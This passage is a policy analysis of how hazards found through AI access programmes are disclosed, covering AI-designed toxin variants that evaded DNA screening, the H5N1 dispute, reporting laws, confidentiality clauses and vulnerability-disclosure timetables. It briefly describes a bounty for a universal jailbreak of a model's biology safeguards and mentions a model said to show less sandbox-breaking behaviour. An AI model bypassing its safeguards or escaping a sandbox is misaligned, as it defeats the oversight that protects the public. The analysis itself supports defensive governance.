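The project began in late 2023, when Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, was preparing a case study for a workshop at the University of Washington. He and two colleagues used AI to write alternative sequences for a known toxin and sent them to four synthesis companies. Nearly all the potentially harmful sequences passed screening, according to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper. A White House biosecurity official who attended the workshop advised them not to distribute the paper.

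The researchers then treated the gap like a software zero-day and kept it private until a fix was in place. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes ten months of confidential work with synthesis companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers. People who could write or install the fix were among the first to learn about the gap. Microsoft's *Paraphrase Project* lists contributors from Battelle, RTX BBN and Aclid, which develop screening software, and from the DNA suppliers Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies.

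In the full study, the team generated more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins, and thousands got past the screening tools. After the update, the tools caught an average of about 97 per cent of the variants the researchers considered most likely to work. WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* reports that a small fraction still got through.

These were computer tests, so they cannot show how many of the missed variants would have been harmful. Several of the researchers also worked for organisations that make or use the tools, which helped them get the fix written and adopted but meant they were partly assessing their own work.

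The update protects people only where a company screens its orders and has installed it. Someone with their own synthesis equipment could bypass these companies. In AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025), James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a co-author of the study, pointed to a 2023 US executive order that encouraged equipment makers to screen their customers. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Screening also starts from known hazards, and an expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said predicting entirely new proteins of concern remained a significant challenge.

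### Who may see the details

After the tools were fixed, Microsoft still had to decide what to publish. It consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Some wanted full publication so that other researchers could reproduce and extend the work, while others wanted to limit the risk of misuse. The Tech reported that the journal *Science* rejected the first version of the paper because it was too vague to reproduce.

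*Science* published the paper on 2 October 2025, about two years after the project began, without the sensitive data and code. Researchers who want them must apply to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, and give their identity, affiliation and intended use. An expert biosecurity committee reviews each request, and approved users sign agreements that include non-disclosure terms. The material is in tiers, from low-risk summaries up to the software used in the study.

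These terms help information spread, as NDAs do between companies in a software supply chain, because without them the authors might not have shared the details with anyone.

The company that did the research also no longer decides who gets access. One IBBIS staff member, Tessa Alexanian, is an author of the paper, so IBBIS is not entirely detached. But it doesn't sell AI models or DNA, and an endowment pays for the scheme, so it has less commercial reason to favour particular applicants. IBBIS does not appear to have published how many requests it has approved or refused, which makes it hard to tell whether the scheme delays legitimate research.

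Unlike most people who report software flaws, the researchers kept some details restricted even after the fix. That seems reasonable, because the fix was incomplete and the withheld code could help someone look for designs that the updated tools still miss. Under the agreement, IBBIS may release material when the risk subsides. This limit is looser than a fixed date and depends on someone reassessing the risk.

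### The bird flu dispute

In 2011 two laboratories produced versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for people. Ron Fouchier led the work at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. H5N1 had killed more than half the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from person to person.

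That December, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the experiments. Flu researchers agreed in January 2012 to pause this type of work. In February, participants at a World Health Organization meeting, mostly flu specialists, favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. The US board reviewed revised versions in March and changed its advice, supporting publication of Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

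Supporters of publication argued that surveillance laboratories needed to know which changes to look for in wild viruses, and that other scientists had to be able to check the results. Opponents replied that only a few laboratories could use the methods for protection, while publication would make them permanently available to anyone. Both arguments were sound, and the experts differed mainly on how likely misuse was and how much publication would improve surveillance. Nobody is known to have used the papers in an attack in the 14 years since, but such an attack would be so rare that this is only weak evidence that the risk is low.

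The bird flu researchers could not ask the journals to wait a few months for a fix, because nothing like the screening update was coming. They also lacked a body like IBBIS. US officials had tried to share the withheld methods only with scientists who needed them, but they ran into legal obstacles, including export controls, and had no working system by March. The board therefore had to choose between publishing everything and withholding the methods from nearly everyone.

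The board's first recommendation also came late, after Fouchier had described his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011. Horvitz's team, by contrast, was advised within weeks of the first tests not to distribute its paper, and could plan accordingly. An AI programme could give partners the same advantage by telling them, before they start, whom to consult if the model produces something dangerous.

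### What the biology programmes' terms cover

OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict their strongest biology capabilities to vetted users. In April 2026, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a model for life sciences research, to selected business customers. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reported that these customers had to work on improving human health, do legitimate research and have strong security controls. In May, the company added Rosalind Biodefense, which pays for vetted developers to use the model to build tools for pandemic preparedness (Buntz, *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access*, 2026). A separate scheme gives approved organisations fuller use of OpenAI's mainline models for biology.

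Anthropic moved later, and in August its Fable 5 model still redirected requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the less capable Opus 5. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* announced that month that the first participants had joined an access programme the company was setting up with the US government. By November, organisations could apply for Claude Mythos 5.2 through a Life Sciences Verification Program, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The verification programme's terms on disclosing hazards do not appear to be public.

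OpenAI prints the terms for its mainline biology scheme on the application form, *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. Customers must tell OpenAI within 24 hours about any suspected misuse of their access, unauthorised access or breach of the terms. But the terms do not appear to require customers to report a biological hazard they discover during approved work to anyone, or to restrict whom they may tell about it.

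The rules on confidentiality therefore come from the customer's main contract with OpenAI, as they do in the cyber programme. If the standard agreement still makes the customer the owner of the model's output, a laboratory could probably publish a dangerous result without breaching its duty of confidentiality. Leaving that decision to the laboratory may be too permissive for a hazard that can't be patched. The laboratory's funder, its safety committee or the law may still prevent publication, but those checks vary between countries and institutions.

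OpenAI's clearest published confidentiality rule in biology applies to people who test its safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single prompt that would bypass the model's safeguards on five biology questions. An NDA covers everything the testers type, receive, find or discuss with the company. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the bounty a permanent private programme and doubled the top reward.

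That NDA covers both the model's answers and the jailbreak, which call for different treatment. The answers might remain dangerous indefinitely, so the case for keeping them confidential is strong. The jailbreak is more like a software flaw, because OpenAI can change its safeguards to block it. If the same prompt worked on another company's model, the tester would have good reason to warn that company, but OpenAI's public summary of the NDA mentions no exception for this.

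Outside proposals for biology have also concentrated on who gets access. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) summarises a framework by Sarah Carter and Greg Butchello for NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats. The framework would place the tightest controls on the riskiest biological AI tools. Access rules reduce the number of people who might produce a dangerous finding, but anyone who has one still needs to know what to do with it.

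### Which findings suit the software approach

| Finding | Is there a fix? | Who should hear first | What can become public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in laboratory or hospital software | Usually | The maintainer | Full details, once users have had time to patch |
| Gap in DNA order screening | Usually, though it may be partial | Makers of screening tools, then synthesis companies | The gap and the results of the fix, with test data under managed access |
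| Way round a model's biology safeguards | Often | The developer, and others whose models share the weakness | That it existed and how long the fix took |
| How often a model makes mistakes or blocks harmless research | No fix needed before sharing | Anyone | The figures, immediately |
| New way to make a pathogen or toxin more harmful | Often none for years | A few public health and biosecurity specialists | Perhaps only a general warning |

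Coordinated disclosure suits the first three rows because somebody can close the gap, and the embargo can end once they have. It does not suit the last row, because nobody can develop, test and distribute a vaccine within the usual 90 days, so publishing at the deadline would expose everyone.

Partners will not always know which row a finding belongs in. A researcher who finds that a redesigned toxin gets past screening has found a fixable gap, but the design may be hazardous wherever someone can make it without placing a screened order. The Wittmann team handled the gap and the designs separately, so synthesis companies got their fix and the public learned of the problem without getting the designs.

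For a hazard with no fix, a confidentiality clause could reasonably last for many years. It would still need an exception for reporting the hazard to a public health authority. Otherwise only a laboratory and an AI company might know about the danger, and neither can organise a vaccine programme or tell surveillance laboratories what to watch for.

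## Can the law override a confidentiality clause or protect those who share?

The law seldom overrides a confidentiality clause before an attack, so whether a partner may warn others about an unexploited flaw usually depends on its contract. Most laws that require companies to report security problems apply only after an attacker has used a flaw or broken into a system, and the reports go mainly to the authorities. The main US law protecting companies that share warnings leaves their contracts in force, so it probably does not release a partner from a promise to keep its findings secret.

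### Duties to report

A contract cannot excuse a company from a legal duty. But the usual exception for disclosures required by law is narrow, because a partner that must tell a regulator about a flaw does not gain the right to tell other companies.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for hardware and software sold in the EU. Its reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026. They apply to manufacturers under Article 14, set out in the European Union's *Reporting obligations of manufacturers* (2024), although the notice in NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) tells "all entities" to report. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available.

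The reports go to ENISA and to a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT), which normally passes them to its counterparts in the other EU countries where the product is sold. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*, a CSIRT may delay passing on a report in exceptional circumstances if it has good security reasons.

The manufacturer must also inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to protect themselves. If the manufacturer is too slow, the CSIRT may inform them instead. This is similar to the large hospital's phone call to the small one, except that the warning comes from the manufacturer and only after attacks have begun. The imaging software may not be covered, because the Act excludes medical devices, which have their own EU rules.

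The duty covers few of the flaws that partners find. Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* explains that a zero-day with no evidence of malicious use does not trigger the duty, and the Act's explanatory notes exempt flaws found through good-faith testing. Attackers are known to have used very few of the flaws credited to Anthropic. But manufacturers must also report severe incidents that affect their products' security. If a thief stole a software company's list of unpatched flaws, the company might have to report the theft even if nobody had used the flaws.

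Microsoft and Palo Alto Networks have to comply for products they sell in the EU because they are manufacturers, but a hospital or bank that only uses a product does not. Open-source stewards, which are organisations such as foundations that support open-source projects, must also comply to the extent that they help develop a product, according to ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026). The stewards' duties start on 11 December 2027, according to Markovic (2026), in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*.

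A partner can trigger these deadlines by telling the manufacturer about an attack. The 24 hours begin when the manufacturer is reasonably certain, after a prompt initial check, that someone has exploited the flaw. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* notes that the information may come from a customer complaint or a news report, and that the duty to report continues after the manufacturer stops supporting the product.

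Other laws require organisations to report attacks on their own systems. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks and other financial firms to report major incidents. In the US, a 2021 rule requires banks to notify their regulators of serious disruptions, and listed companies must disclose material incidents to investors through the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

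A broader US rule is pending under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA). Congress passed the act in 2022, but companies have no duties under it until the government publishes the final rule and it takes effect. Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* reports that the rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, after missing a September target. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* expects the final rule to take effect in early 2027. The government estimated that its 2024 proposal would apply to about 316,000 organisations. An incident would have to actually jeopardise a system or the information on it to trigger the duty to report, so finding a flaw would not be enough.

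China has the broadest reporting duty. Since September 2021, companies in China that make software or network equipment have had to tell the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology about any flaw in their own products within two days of learning about it, whether or not anyone has exploited it. Under the same rule, people who find a flaw generally may not publish it before a patch is available, and may not give unpublished details to anyone abroad except the product's maker.

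A partner that warns a Chinese manufacturer should therefore expect the Chinese government to learn of the flaw within days, even if the manufacturer has agreed to an embargo. If the rule had existed in 2017, Huawei and other Chinese companies with early notice of Meltdown and Spectre would have had to report the flaws in their own products to the ministry. The rule could also stop a partner's researchers in China from warning a hospital in another country, even if the AI developer's contract allowed it.

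| Law | Who must report | What triggers the duty | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of digital products sold in the EU | Learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in the product | 24 hours, then 72 hours, then 14 days after a fix or workaround |
| DORA | Financial firms in the EU | A major incident | 4 hours after classing it as major, and normally within 24 hours of learning of it |
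| US bank regulators' 2021 rule | US banks | An incident that seriously disrupts the bank, or is likely to | 36 hours after the bank determines this |
| SEC rules | Listed companies | An incident the company judges material to investors | Four business days after that judgement |
| CIRCIA (as proposed) | Mainly larger organisations in 16 critical sectors | A substantial incident, or a ransom payment | 72 hours, or 24 hours for a ransom |
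| China's 2021 rule | Makers of software and network equipment in China | Any flaw in their own products | Two days |

### What the US sharing law protects

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 encourages companies to exchange warnings voluntarily. The U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats* contains the basic permission, which lets a company share a "cyber threat indicator" or a "defensive measure" with another company or the federal government for a cybersecurity purpose, "notwithstanding any other provision of law".

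The terms "indicator" and "defensive measure" are broad enough to cover most warnings about software. The U.S. Code (2017) defines an indicator to include a security vulnerability. It now defines a defensive measure to include a procedure that mitigates a known or suspected vulnerability. If the large hospital described the flaw in the imaging software and the feature to switch off, the Act would cover both parts of its message. The Act would probably not cover a report on how often the model raises false alarms, because that describes the model and not a threat to anyone's system.

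Under the U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024), courts must promptly dismiss lawsuits against a private company for sharing or receiving a warning if it followed the Act's rules. The company must remove personal information that it knows is unrelated to the threat and send any warnings to the federal government through channels the Act recognises. Competitors may exchange warnings without breaching antitrust law, as long as they do not also swap prices, customer lists or business plans. Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026* notes further safeguards for legal privilege and against regulators' use of what companies share.

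None of this appears to release a partner from its contract. Under section 1507 (*Construction and preemption* in the U.S. Code), nothing in the Act is to "amend, repeal, or supersede" any current or future contract between companies. The permission to share therefore removes obstacles in other laws but leaves a company bound by its contracts. A partner that broke a confidentiality clause to warn a competitor could have a complete defence to an antitrust claim and still lose if the AI developer sued for breach of contract.

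The developer probably has the better argument that it can sue over sharing that follows the Act, although there seems to be little case law on the point. The partner's lawyers could cite the liability section, which bars any lawsuit over such sharing and, read alone, would seem to protect the partner. But if the developer could not enforce the contract in court, the Act would in effect have superseded it, which section 1507 rules out. Even if the partner won, the developer might still end the partner's access to the model without going to court.

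The Act also supports some restrictions on sharing. Anyone who receives a warning must obey any lawful limits the sender placed on it. If Anthropic told a partner about a flaw and forbade it to tell others, the partner would lose the Act's protection by passing the warning on. It is less clear that the rule applies when the partner's own staff use the model to find the flaw, because it is doubtful that Anthropic has "shared" the finding with them.

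Sharing under the Act is voluntary, so a company has no duty to send a warning or to act on one. Warning one organisation does not entitle others to the same information. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) notes that Congress could make sharing compulsory for some organisations, such as security companies, cloud providers, banks and hospitals. That would change the position of a partner bound by a strict confidentiality clause, because section 1507 preserves any duty under another law to give information to the federal government.

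### Whether the Act will lapse

Congress wrote the Act to expire on 30 September 2025 and has since renewed it only for short periods. It lapsed during the government shutdown that autumn and again briefly in early 2026. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (Brown, 2026) reports that on 3 February President Trump signed an extension to 30 September 2026, which also covered the earlier gap. In September Congress extended the Act again through a temporary funding bill, as *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (Federal News Network, 2026) reported, and it now expires on 11 December 2026.

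Most of Congress seems to want a long renewal. The House has passed a defence bill whose section 1706 would extend the Act through 2035 and add a definition of AI, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that banks and utilities were among the industries lobbying for this in November.

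The obstacle has been Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the Act. He told Roll Call that he would support a long renewal if it also banned the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). The defence bill could bypass his committee. On 3 December, Senate majority leader John Thune began the process for a vote on a large package that would fund the government and might include the defence bill. *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (Richman, 2026) reports that negotiators were still working on the text. It was not clear whether section 1706 would be in it.

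A lapse would not change any partner's confidentiality clause, but warnings that partners sent afterwards would lose the Act's protection. Warnings they had already sent would stay protected. The Congressional Research Service warns that companies might then share less, and that the market for cybersecurity services could even collapse. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange warnings, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" since the long-term law expired, though he thought the uncertainty had possibly discouraged new organisations from starting to share. His experience is weak evidence about a permanent expiry, because the lapses so far have been brief and companies could reasonably expect Congress to renew the law.

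### Whistleblowers

Some US laws protect people who report wrongdoing, even if their contracts forbid it. The SEC's Rule 21F-17 bars anyone from impeding a person from telling SEC staff about a possible breach of securities law, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. If an AI developer misled its investors about its model's safety, an engineer at a partner company could report this to the SEC despite the contract.

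The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected breach of the law. Employers are supposed to mention this protection in confidentiality agreements with staff and contractors. An employer that leaves it out cannot claim extra damages or legal fees if it later sues that person over trade secrets. The protection covers claims under trade secret law, so a company might still argue that the person broke a contract.

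Both laws are too narrow to cover most findings. A flaw in imaging software is usually a mistake rather than a breach of the law, so there may be no wrongdoing to report. The laws protect individuals, but the confidentiality clause binds the hospital as an organisation. They also cover reports to only a few recipients, and the small hospital is not one of them. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, protects certain employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic dangers, but a partner's staff are not the developer's employees.

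A partner could also ask a court not to enforce the clause on the ground that it is against public policy. US courts sometimes refuse to enforce a contract when the harm to the public clearly outweighs the parties' interest in it, and a clause that stopped a hospital from warning others about a danger to patients could plausibly meet that test. But the hospital would find out whether a court agreed only after breaking the contract. Few lawyers would advise relying on this argument if the developer could give permission instead.

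### A bank finds a flaw in its supplier's product

Suppose a US bank in a restricted access programme has customers in the EU. Its payment software comes from a supplier that also sells the product in Europe. The bank's contract with the AI developer requires it to keep everything it learns in the programme confidential, except where the law requires disclosure. The developer's model finds a serious flaw in the payment software, and there is no sign that anyone has exploited it.

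At this stage the bank has no duty under the reporting laws in the table, because it did not make the software and has not been attacked. Having EU customers does not change this. Even if the supplier knew of the flaw, the Cyber Resilience Act would not require the supplier to report anything.

The bank would like to tell the supplier and the community banks that use the same software. The 2015 Act would protect it from antitrust claims for doing so, but probably not from a claim by the AI developer. The bank's contract with the supplier may also include a confidentiality clause or a ban on testing the software, and the Act preserves those terms too. So the bank needs a carve-out or the developer's permission. Glasswing partners have had that permission since May 2026, at least for their older models, but the developer cannot waive the supplier's terms.

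Two weeks later, the bank's security staff see in their logs that criminals are trying to use the flaw. Once the supplier is reasonably certain of this, it has 24 hours to send the EU authorities an early warning and must also inform affected users. The bank still has no duty under the Cyber Resilience Act, but if it built the faulty component into a banking app that it offers to customers in the EU, it would probably count as the app's manufacturer and have to report as well.

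The law therefore depends on the supplier hearing about the attacks, and the bank's confidentiality clause may prevent the bank from explaining the flaw behind them. The bank could instead send the supplier its logs as evidence of the attacks and leave out the model's finding. It got the logs from its own systems without using the model, so a clause limited to what it learned in the programme should not cover them. The supplier would then have to find the flaw itself, which would take time, and criminals are already using the flaw.

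If the criminals get into the bank's systems and the incident is serious enough, the bank must tell its US regulator within 36 hours. Any EU subsidiary that suffers a major incident must report it under DORA. A listed bank must also tell investors if the incident is material, and Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* predicts that this duty will continue alongside CIRCIA. The exception for legally required disclosures allows all these reports, but they would do little to help a community bank, because reports to regulators are mostly confidential and the SEC lets companies leave out technical details if disclosing them would hamper their response. The community bank's best hope is a warning from the supplier, although EU law may not oblige the supplier to contact customers in the United States.

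### Bills in 2026

No bill introduced in 2026 appears to void contract terms that forbid cyber warnings. Gottheimer asked Anthropic to drop such terms in May, but his main AI bill since then, the American AI Security Act, is about testing models. Introduced with Representative Mike Lawler on 10 November, it would require developers to let the National Security Agency examine powerful models before release, whereas the reviews in President Trump's June executive order are voluntary. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* mentions no limits on confidentiality clauses in the bill.

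Disclose.io, a project that promotes legal protection for security researchers, reviewed ten state bills on frontier AI in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026). All ten regulate developers, and none legally protects researchers who use AI to look for flaws.

Congress has voided secrecy terms before. The Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 voids terms in standard contracts that stop customers from posting honest reviews, and the Speak Out Act of 2022 makes some NDAs unenforceable in sexual harassment cases. Congress could add an exception to section 1507 so that no contract could stop a company from privately warning a maintainer or another user of the same software about a flaw. The exception would fit naturally in the House's section 1706, which already updates the 2015 Act for AI.

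## How can a programme share findings without helping attackers?

A partner can make a finding safer to share by leaving out details that only an attacker needs, choosing recipients who can act on it, and timing the message around the patch. Before a patch exists, instructions for blocking the attack are usually the most useful message, because they protect people at once and reveal less than a full report. AI developers have published timetables for disclosing flaws they find, but these don't cover flaws that partners find, so a programme needs its own rules.

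### What the message contains

The large hospital could send the small one four kinds of message about the imaging software. One describes a mitigation, a step that blocks an attack without removing the flaw.

| Message | What the small hospital can do | What an attacker learns if it leaks |
|---|---|---|
| A patch | Remove the flaw | Which code changed, and so roughly where the flaw was |
| A mitigation, such as "switch off image import" | Block the attack at once, but lose a feature | Which feature to search |
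| A warning without detail, such as "expect a critical update on Tuesday" | Arrange staff and list the affected machines | That the product has a serious flaw |
| Full detail, with an exploit | Test its systems and look for signs of past attacks | How to attack |

Mitigations stay useful after a fix exists, because the fix can take weeks to reach users. In mid-October 2026 Linux developers fixed a flaw that could let an attacker take over some servers through the internet without logging in. Xinyang Ge of Anthropic had reported it, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). On 31 October Ubuntu and Red Hat, two of the main Linux distributors, were still working on their updates. Their users could switch off a networking feature called multipath TCP, or add a firewall rule to block packets carrying certain rarely used options. The researcher Marcus Hutchins found about 2.1 million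 servers reachable through the feature and saw scans that seemed to be looking for the flaw.

The firewall rule shows an attacker which packets to study. That did little harm in late October, when anyone could already read the four-line fix, but a month earlier it would have been a strong clue. The instruction to switch off multipath TCP would have revealed less, because it names a whole feature rather than particular packets. A partner that warns others before a patch exists should therefore choose the least specific instruction that works, even if it disables more than necessary.

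A warning without detail reveals the least, but the details may soon follow. On 20 October the PHP Foundation announced that a critical patch was coming for PHP, and the next day it released the patch, which fixed the flaw that three parties had reported within six weeks. Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts to exploit the flaw in the hours before the public announcement, tens of thousands in the next 45 minutes and hundreds of thousands within two hours, according to ITPro's *CISA urges federal agencies to patch after PHP exploits observed*. By 23 October the security company CrowdStrike had seen no successful attack, which it explained by saying that attackers had to adapt the published code to each website's setup (MeriTalk's *CISA Sets Oct. 29 Deadline for Federal Agencies to Fix Critical PHP Flaws*).

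The Foundation's notice may not have caused the early attempts, because the details had also leaked onto the forum Hacker News a day early. Akamai, which runs a large network for delivering websites, complained that researchers and vendors had then raced to publish, according to the 30 October edition of Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). One researcher posted a reconstruction of the flaw before the patch existed. Akamai advises companies to send out filters that block the attack, warn customers privately, and publish their analysis only after the official notice. Akamai sells such filters, so the advice suits its business, but the order is sensible for a partner too.

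The maintainer and companies that write filters or detection tools need full detail, but few other recipients do. A programme could let vetted researchers apply for the details it doesn't publish, as the DNA screening study did with its test data.

### Who may pass the message on

Security teams label messages to show how far a recipient may pass them on. The usual labels come from FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*. The sender chooses the label, and a recipient that wants to share the message more widely than the label allows must get the sender's explicit permission.

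| Label | Who may receive the message | Effect on a warning about the imaging software |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individual recipients | The small hospital's security chief could not tell the technician who runs the viewer |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | The technician could switch off the import feature |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, and clients who need to know | A security company could warn the hospitals it protects |
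| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels | Hospitals could warn each other |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | The large hospital could post it online |

TLP:AMBER suits many warnings about unpatched flaws, but it lets recipients share them only within their own organisation and with its clients, which FIRST defines as those who receive security services from it. A security company may therefore warn a hospital it protects. Read literally, though, the rule bars a hospital from passing a warning to the outside company that runs its computers, and small hospitals often depend on such companies. The sender can fix this by adding a line that allows recipients to tell their suppliers.

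The large hospital could also send its warning to the health sector's ISAC. It would not have to work out which hospitals run the software, and the ISAC could leave out the name of the hospital that found the flaw. But many recipients will not use the software, and the small hospital won't receive the warning if it isn't a member.

A TLP:AMBER message sent through an ISAC might stay with a few analysts or go to hundreds of hospitals, because FIRST allows an "organisation" to be as broad as all the members of a sharing body. AMBER is the default label at CI-ISAC, an Australian body for critical infrastructure, according to its *Traffic Light Protocol Designations* (2023). A partner should ask how its ISAC interprets the label before sending anything about an unpatched flaw.

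TLP depends on trust because its labels are not legally binding, as the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency notes (CISA, 2022). A US recipient that ignores a label might still lose the protection of the 2015 sharing law. A programme could make the labels binding on partners by writing them into its contract, but the small hospital has not signed one. Labels also do not prevent accidents. Hackaday reported that in October someone sent a batch of Linux kernel flaws to the public mailing list instead of the private one.

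### When developers publish their own discoveries

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a policy for flaws they find in other people's software. A partner that uses their models to find a flaw has no equivalent timetable. Glasswing's May 2026 terms refer only to responsible-disclosure norms.

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets new deadlines for flaws the company reports from 1 January 2027. Flaws reported earlier keep the 90-day deadline. For a critical or high-severity flaw, Anthropic will aim to publish details for defenders after 30 days, or as soon as a patch comes out if that is earlier. The target is 45 days for other flaws and seven days for any flaw that attackers are already exploiting.

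A maintainer who is making progress can ask Anthropic for 14 more days, or seven more if attackers are exploiting the flaw. If a maintainer does not reply within 15 days, Anthropic aims to take the finding to an outside coordinator. It normally holds back full technical details until 30 days after a patch, to give users time to install it.

Suppose Anthropic reports a critical flaw in the imaging software on 4 January 2027, and nobody is exploiting it. The table shows the policy's default dates, counted from the report.

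| Date | If the maintainer releases a patch on day 20 | If the maintainer never replies |
|---|---|---|
| 4 January (day 0) | Anthropic sends the report | Anthropic sends the report |
| 19 January (day 15) | Nothing, because the maintainer has replied | Anthropic turns to an outside coordinator |
| 24 January (day 20) | The patch comes out, and Anthropic can publish details for defenders | Nothing |
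| 3 February (day 30) | Nothing, because the patch came first | Anthropic publishes details for defenders, although no patch exists |
| 23 February (day 50) | Anthropic publishes full technical details | No date, because the 30-day wait starts only when there is a patch |

If the patch comes out on day 20, the small hospital has 30 days to install it before the full details are published. Many organisations take longer. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reported an ENISA survey in which 45 per cent of EU companies that manage IT services said they needed over three months to install critical patches on their most important systems. But a capable attacker may be able to work out the flaw from the patch within hours, so delaying the details further would mainly hold back less skilled attackers.

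If the maintainer never replies, the small hospital learns of the flaw on day 30 and has no patch to install. Its safety then depends on what Anthropic publishes. The affected versions and a mitigation would help the hospital most, but the policy does not specify how much detail defenders get at this stage.

Vendors in the Zero Day Initiative's cases have typically taken more than three months to release a fix. At that pace, most critical flaws would still be unpatched when Anthropic's deadline passed, even with a 14-day extension, and many could become public without a fix. The new deadline makes sense if attackers would soon find the flaws anyway, or if maintainers can work much faster with the draft patches that Anthropic includes when it can.

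The deadline may also be longer than Claude's severity rating suggests. Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's rating when the two ratings differ, and maintainers have rated far fewer flaws high or critical than Claude has. Many flaws that Claude rates high or critical will therefore get 45 days. Anthropic can change a deadline in exceptional circumstances, so the small hospital cannot rely on these dates.

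OpenAI sets no fixed deadlines for disclosure. Its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) says the company usually waits for the vendor's consent before publishing a flaw. It may publish without consent if attackers are exploiting the flaw, it cannot reach the vendor, or the vendor is not acting diligently. It can also privately tell bodies such as CISA without the vendor's agreement. *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) says OpenAI expects its models to find more flaws and more complex ones, which may take longer to fix.

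OpenAI's work on Linux in October 2026 supports that reasoning. Hackaday reported that in a ten-day scan, which used about $1.2 million in computing credits, an unreleased model produced 948 working exploits that would let an ordinary user take full control of a machine. If OpenAI had reported all these flaws at once with a 30-day deadline, it might have had to publish hundreds of them before anyone could write fixes. It is instead reporting the most critical flaws first and submitting patches.

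However, other contributors patched more than 100 other Linux flaws of the same kind during those ten days. Many people are clearly searching the same code, so keeping a flaw secret for long is risky.

Anthropic keeps the deadlines but tries to agree a pace with the maintainer before sending many reports to one project. This makes each deadline more realistic, but flaws Anthropic has not yet reported have no deadline.

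A programme could apply the developer's timetable to partners' findings as well. If several people find the same flaw, the deadline should run from the first report. Otherwise, if a partner reports a flaw on 4 January and Anthropic reports it again on 29 January, the two deadlines would confuse the maintainer and could keep users waiting 25 days longer.

### Proving that a finding exists

Outsiders can use Anthropic's ledger of hashes to check its secret findings later. The Anthropic page that explains the ledger describes the following steps:

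1. Anthropic writes up the finding as a file with set fields. It sorts the fields and removes the spaces between them, so that the same contents always produce exactly the same text.
2. It runs the text through SHA-3-512, a public formula that turns any text into a string of 512 bits. Changing a single character produces a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from the string, or to find another text that gives the same one.
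3. It publishes the string, which is the hash, with the date.
4. After it has told the maintainer, it adds the discovery date, the severity ratings and the status of the finding.
5. When the disclosure window closes, it names the project and publishes the original text. Anyone can run the formula on that text and compare the result with the hash.

An attacker who has the hash of a short text may be able to guess the text. If Anthropic hashed only the words "flaw in the import feature of the imaging software", an attacker could hash thousands of similar phrases until one matched. The text Anthropic actually hashes contains a long technical description and usually a second hash, of the file that demonstrates the flaw, so guessing it is not feasible.

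If someone independent saved a copy of the ledger, outsiders can confirm that the text existed when the hash appeared without trusting Anthropic's dates. But a matching hash cannot prove that the flaw is real, that Claude found it without human help, that attackers did not already know about it, or that Anthropic told the maintainer promptly.

A dishonest developer could publish hashes of hundreds of guesses and later reveal only the correct ones. Anthropic's rule against removing hashes makes this easier to notice, because outsiders can count the entries whose contents Anthropic never reveals. They still cannot tell why Anthropic withdrew one of these entries, since the ledger shows only its hash and date.

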